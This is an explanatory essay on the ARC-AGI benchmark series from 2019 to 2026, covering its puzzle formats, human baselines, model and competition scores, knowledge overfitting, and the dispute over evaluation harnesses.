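To show that a toy environment is a step towards more general systems, researchers could start with several copies of the same model. They would train half in the environment and half with the best ordinary training available, using the same amount of computing power for each group. They would then put both groups through the rest of a normal training process and test them on tasks unrelated to the environment. The environment would count as a step if the first group scored higher, and still did so when the researchers repeated the experiment with larger models.

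The evidence for new ability would be stronger if the first group also solved problems that the others could not solve in many thousands of attempts. If removing one feature of the environment, such as hidden information, made a particular gain disappear, that would help to show what the first group had learned from practice.

None of the game experiments above meets this standard. GlyphBench comes close to the first comparison, but it has only one training run of each kind and no further training afterwards. SPIRAL's small gains on models that had already learned to reason suggest that much of the lead might disappear. Researchers could test agents that start without pretraining, as in XLand, by moving them to a simulator built by another team and measuring whether they learn its tasks faster than new agents do.

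## The ARC-AGI puzzles from 2019 to 2026

The ARC puzzles, the best-known simple test of recent years, have been used both to measure AI systems and to give developers a target. François Chollet published them in 2019, together with the efficiency measure described earlier. Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has run yearly competitions on them under the name ARC-AGI. On each of the three versions, language models began near zero and later came close to full marks. The puzzles are therefore a good case for studying what people inferred when systems failed and then passed a simple test, and how well those inferences held up.

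### A puzzle in the style of versions 1 and 2

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. As in ConceptARC, the solver infers a rule from grid pairs, typically three, and applies it to a new grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models receive the colours as digits. The solver gets two attempts.

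Here is a small invented puzzle of the same kind, in which 0 is the background.

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test

2 2 0 0 0        2 2 0 3 3        6 6 0 0 4
2 2 0 0 3        0 0 0 3 3        6 6 0 0 4
0 0 0 0 3        0 0 0 3 0        0 0 4 4 4

becomes          becomes          becomes

2 2 0 0 0        0 0 0 3 3
2 2 0 0 0        0 0 0 3 3            ?
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 3 0
```

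In the first example, the 2s stay and the 3s disappear. The rule could be to keep colour 2, to keep the shape on the left, or to keep the wider shape. The second example rules out all of these, because the shape that stays has colour 3, is on the right and is no wider than the other. Keeping the shape with more cells fits both examples. In the test grid, this means removing the four 6s and keeping the five 4s.

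The examples also fit the rule "keep the shape that contains a solid 2 × 2 square", which would leave the 6s. A solver that can't decide between the two rules could use one attempt on each, and a careful designer would add a third example that fits only one of them. Random guessing is hopeless, since even a solver that knew the size of the answer would have 10¹⁵ ways to fill its 15 cells.

To solve this puzzle, a person has to see touching cells of one colour as an object and compare two small numbers. Psychologists call such concepts core knowledge, and children typically have them before the age of four. The ARC puzzles rely on core knowledge about objects, basic topology (such as inside and outside) and simple arithmetic, but not on language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has a different rule, which is meant to make preparing in advance impossible.

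### Human testing and hidden puzzles

Two people who tried the private puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. For version 2, which came out in March 2025, the organisers rented computers in San Diego and tested participants in person so that the puzzles would not leak, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Greg Kamradt. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved each one in the final set.

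Version 2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The organisers test commercial models on the semi-private set and accept some risk of leaks, because these models run on their developers' servers and a company could in principle keep a copy of any puzzle its model receives. They keep the other set fully private for the competition, in which entries run on limited hardware without internet access.

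### Games instead of grids

Version 3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, again using only core knowledge. *Schema* (2026) adds that the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and that each new level of a game recombines what the earlier levels introduced. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

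The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a person playing for the first time needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a actions, with a > h, the agent earns (h/a)² of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. An agent takes as many actions as the person on level 1, takes 60 instead of 30 on level 2, and never completes level 3. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6 = 25%, although it completed two of the three levels. An agent that completed every level but took ten times as many actions as a person on each would score 1%.

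At the launch, the organisers announced that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The human figure is the share of games that people can complete, whereas the AI figure is an efficiency score. OpenAI later estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on that measure. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but even 48% was far above what any AI system could score in March.

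### Scores on versions 1 and 2

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of version 1's private puzzles by program synthesis, searching for a short program that reproduces the examples. By early 2024 the record was about 34%. The organisers' paper *ARC-AGI-2* notes that developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. Yet the models' scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, so training larger models on text had helped very little on these puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the record rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition.

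In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the public training puzzles, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the organisers' spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet called the result a surprising and important step and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. But he also warned against reading too much into it, and the foundation's report *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) cautioned that "passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI".

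Version 2 kept the format but had more complex rules. The launch scores listed by eWeek included 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1, 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.0% for Claude 3.7. The 2025 competition closed in November with a winning score of 24.03%, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team, NVARC, generated large amounts of synthetic training data and kept training its model during the test on the examples in each new puzzle.

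Many of the strongest systems of 2025 used what the organisers call a refinement loop. In the invented puzzle above, a model might first write a program that keeps colour 2. The program gets the first example right and the second wrong, and the model uses this error to write a better program. Late in 2025 the company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score on version 2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The method needs examples to check each attempt against, so a system that does well this way may be much weaker at tasks with no way to check whether an idea is right.

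GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On version 1, ten of the entries listed there since June have the same score, 98.5%. Because of this ceiling effect, version 1 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

### What small systems can solve

Very small networks can also solve many of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and solved 45% of version 1 and 8% of version 2. The network keeps a draft answer and a set of numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times from the question, the draft and the old notes, then uses them to revise the draft. It can run this cycle up to 16 times. It was not trained on general text.

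CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and solved 20% of version 1's evaluation puzzles. It starts with a new, untrained network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The training takes about 20 minutes and aims to make the description of the puzzle's grids as short as possible, counting both the network and any details it fails to capture. A rule such as "keep the shape with more cells" is much shorter than a list of all the cells in every answer, so a network that produces a short description will often have captured the rule.

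GPT-4o, which could translate, write programs and hold a conversation, scored 5%, while the Tiny Recursive Model, which can only solve these puzzles, scored nine times as much. The two may not have faced the same puzzles, but the difference is large enough to conclude that scores in this range did not rank systems by generality.

The small systems are better evidence about how much a network can learn from very little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the public version 1 puzzles and 7% of version 2. Vakde likes the puzzles for this purpose because there are only about 1,000 of them and every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. The organisers arranged this so that everyone could learn the necessary core knowledge.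 But it also lets developers prepare for hidden puzzles by training their systems on new combinations of familiar concepts, as NVARC did with its synthetic data.

A program can even make progress without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, which searches for short programs and uses hand-written detectors for core concepts to decide which ones to try. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in version 2's public evaluation set (13.33%), for about $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the 12.64% scored by the third-placed entry of 2025, but that entry was tested on private puzzles, while AlexNot's developers could look at theirs. When they combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, the two scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the methods solve partly different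 puzzles.

All the small learned systems did far worse on version 2 than on version 1, so for a while version 2 was better for telling narrow systems from broad ones. That advantage is shrinking. By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. Scores of 85% and above still come from much larger systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard with an open language model of 176 billion parameters, about 25,000 times the size of the Tiny Recursive Model. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step checks and revises their answers.

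### Knowledge overfitting

High scores from large models could also come from what Chollet and colleagues call knowledge overfitting. A hidden test set reveals ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes training examples and fails on new ones. But a reasoning model can adapt what it has learned to somewhat different problems. If it has trained on a great many public puzzles and the hidden puzzles come from the same distribution, it can do well on the hidden ones without being able to handle an unfamiliar kind of task. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same effect with MuSR.

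The organisers noticed the problem while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to green (3) and magenta (6), the colours ARC uses for these digits. The organisers concluded that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. They could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately, or how much it had helped.

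Knowing the colour code proves that the model had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have been online since 2019. It does not prove that the score is much too high. Researchers could investigate this by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, as Debnath and colleagues did with the names in block problems. This would remove the cue that a puzzle comes from ARC, but a model could still benefit from having practised similar rules. Testing for that requires puzzles that use the same core knowledge in unfamiliar ways.

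Version 3 came close to being such a test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.78% on version 3. But unlike version 2, version 3 required exploration, rewarded efficiency and needed memory over many moves, so the 85-point drop cannot be used to estimate knowledge overfitting. Some of the drop also had a much simpler cause.

### The harness dispute

The organisers tested every company's models on version 3 with the same deliberately plain harness. After GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, did badly, OpenAI looked at the records of the model's games and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

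OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans and insights behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen in these games has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens. After a hundred moves, it would no longer have included the beginning of the game.

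OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use the model, and that a benchmark always measures a model together with less visible choices about its set-up.

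ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach without provider-specific settings to make comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. Since September it has published scores for two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the "provider adapter", it also keeps its reasoning, and the provider's software condenses long conversations. The table combines standard scores from *Tycho* (2026), a paper about another harness, with scores from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

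| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores all came from the same kind of plain harness, so they show that the models themselves improved greatly within eight months. The public results list gives the higher score where a model has two, so it shows a jump from 30% for Claude Opus 5 to nearly 100% for GPT-6 Astra. With the standard harness, the scores were 30% and 63%.

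A common harness prevents a company from hiding a great deal of help in its own software, but it does not put all models at the same disadvantage. The provider adapter added 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score and only 16 or 17 to Claude Fable 5.2's. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trailed it by 2 with the adapter. The standard score partly measures how well a model can work from its own notes. This is a real ability that people with poor memories rely on, but it is an odd requirement for a test of learning.

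ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a further result that supports OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. Reasoning more at each move made a large difference only when the model had lost its earlier reasoning, as one would expect if much of the extra effort went into working out the game again.

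Other harnesses give the model a method as well as a memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that instructs the model to write a program simulating the game, predict the result of each action, revise the program whenever a prediction fails, and plan with the program once it is reliable. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. It scored 13.3% in the organisers' test, but the two runs had different budgets. At the end of July, *Tycho*, using Claude Opus 5, became the first harness to score 100% on the public games.

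A developer who supplies this method has solved part of the task for the model, much as Evans did for geometric puzzles in the 1960s. The provider adapter only preserves the model's earlier reasoning, as it would in any long conversation, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is much harder to credit to people who had studied the games. ARC Prize observed that this model described game mechanics as logical rules and tracked them in a shorthand it invented, which is close to the instructions GPT-5.6 received in the other harness. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These scores do not show how much the model had practised on the public games or similar ones, so knowledge overfitting may still be part of the explanation.

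### Comparison with mathematics and paid work

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, by the time it scored 7.8%. The conjecture states that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, called the score "scandalous" for a model otherwise so capable.

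The later results cast doubt on using the low score as evidence that mathematics, though difficult, does not require the ability to find one's way in an unfamiliar situation. With its memory intact, the same model scored 38.3% on the public games, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. It had also beaten randomly generated challenges in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after its training data ended. The low score reflected performance under unusual conditions, and many readers mistook it for a measure of the model's competence.

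According to Faisal, the organisers have since said that recent AI proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, used the same toolkit as version 3: setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. If that is right, a model that had already proved a famous conjecture by July must have had much of this toolkit then, and its score of 7.8% was a poor measure of it.

High scores can also mislead. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. With the provider adapter, the two models had scored 99.9% and 97.7% on version 3, so nobody could have told from those scores that one would complete about twice as many projects as the other.

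GPT-6 Astra's results show that a system can learn new games as efficiently as people and still fail at most paid remote work. Version 3 leaves out language and world knowledge by design, whereas a freelance project may depend on understanding what a client wants, knowing the conventions of a trade and checking a large piece of work for mistakes. The results do not show which of these abilities GPT-6 Astra lacked. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The near-perfect scores are strong evidence of this ability for one kind of game.

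### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competitions on 4 December. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries. Four teams passed 85% on version 2's private puzzles, the target for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%. On version 3, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for that version remains unclaimed because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires a score of 100%.

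These scores are in some ways more impressive than those of the commercial models. The entries ran offline, so companies couldn't collect the puzzles and teams couldn't query a larger model. Frieder's version 2 system had twelve hours on four modest graphics cards, or about three minutes per puzzle if that time covered all 240 hidden puzzles.

Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers. Their system keeps a complete record of what a model has seen and done in a game and lets the model search this record with code. Like the provider adapter, it improves results by giving the model a better memory.

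### What the series predicted

The organisers were right that larger language models alone would not solve the puzzles. Scores on version 1 hardly rose as models grew 10,000-fold, but they rose quickly once systems could search, reason at length or adapt during the test. In this respect, the puzzles exposed a real limitation and showed when developers began to overcome it.

Their forecasts of how long the remaining gaps would last were less accurate. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching the target accuracy on the first two versions was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas. Before the end of the year, four teams had met the target within the competition's limits on hardware and time. Frieder, whose system also passed 85% on the public leaderboard, attributes its performance to many complementary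 choices rather than any single decisive one. Better open models probably contributed a great deal, and those models arguably contain new ideas. Still, nobody needed the separate breakthrough in efficiency that Chollet and colleagues had thought necessary.

Version 3 was meant to last longer. Version 1 had lasted five years before o3, and version 2 about 16 months before a model passed 90%. On version 3, a model reached 99.9% after a little over five months, though only with the provider adapter. When the organisers previewed version 3 in 2025, they wrote of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder). That statement could still be true, since it does not imply that closing the gap would be enough, but it turned out to be of little practical use for judging how far away AGI was.

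TBPN Digest (2026) reported from a March interview with Mike Knoop that work on version 4 of ARC-AGI had begun and that a fifth version was planned. Version 4 is now due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

This could change what the series measures. Until now, its puzzles were meant to be easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. Most people rarely have an idea that is new to everyone, so if version 4 requires one, a machine could fail it and still be as capable as an ordinary person. If it requires only ideas that are new to the solver, the organisers will have to decide what counts as new for a language model.
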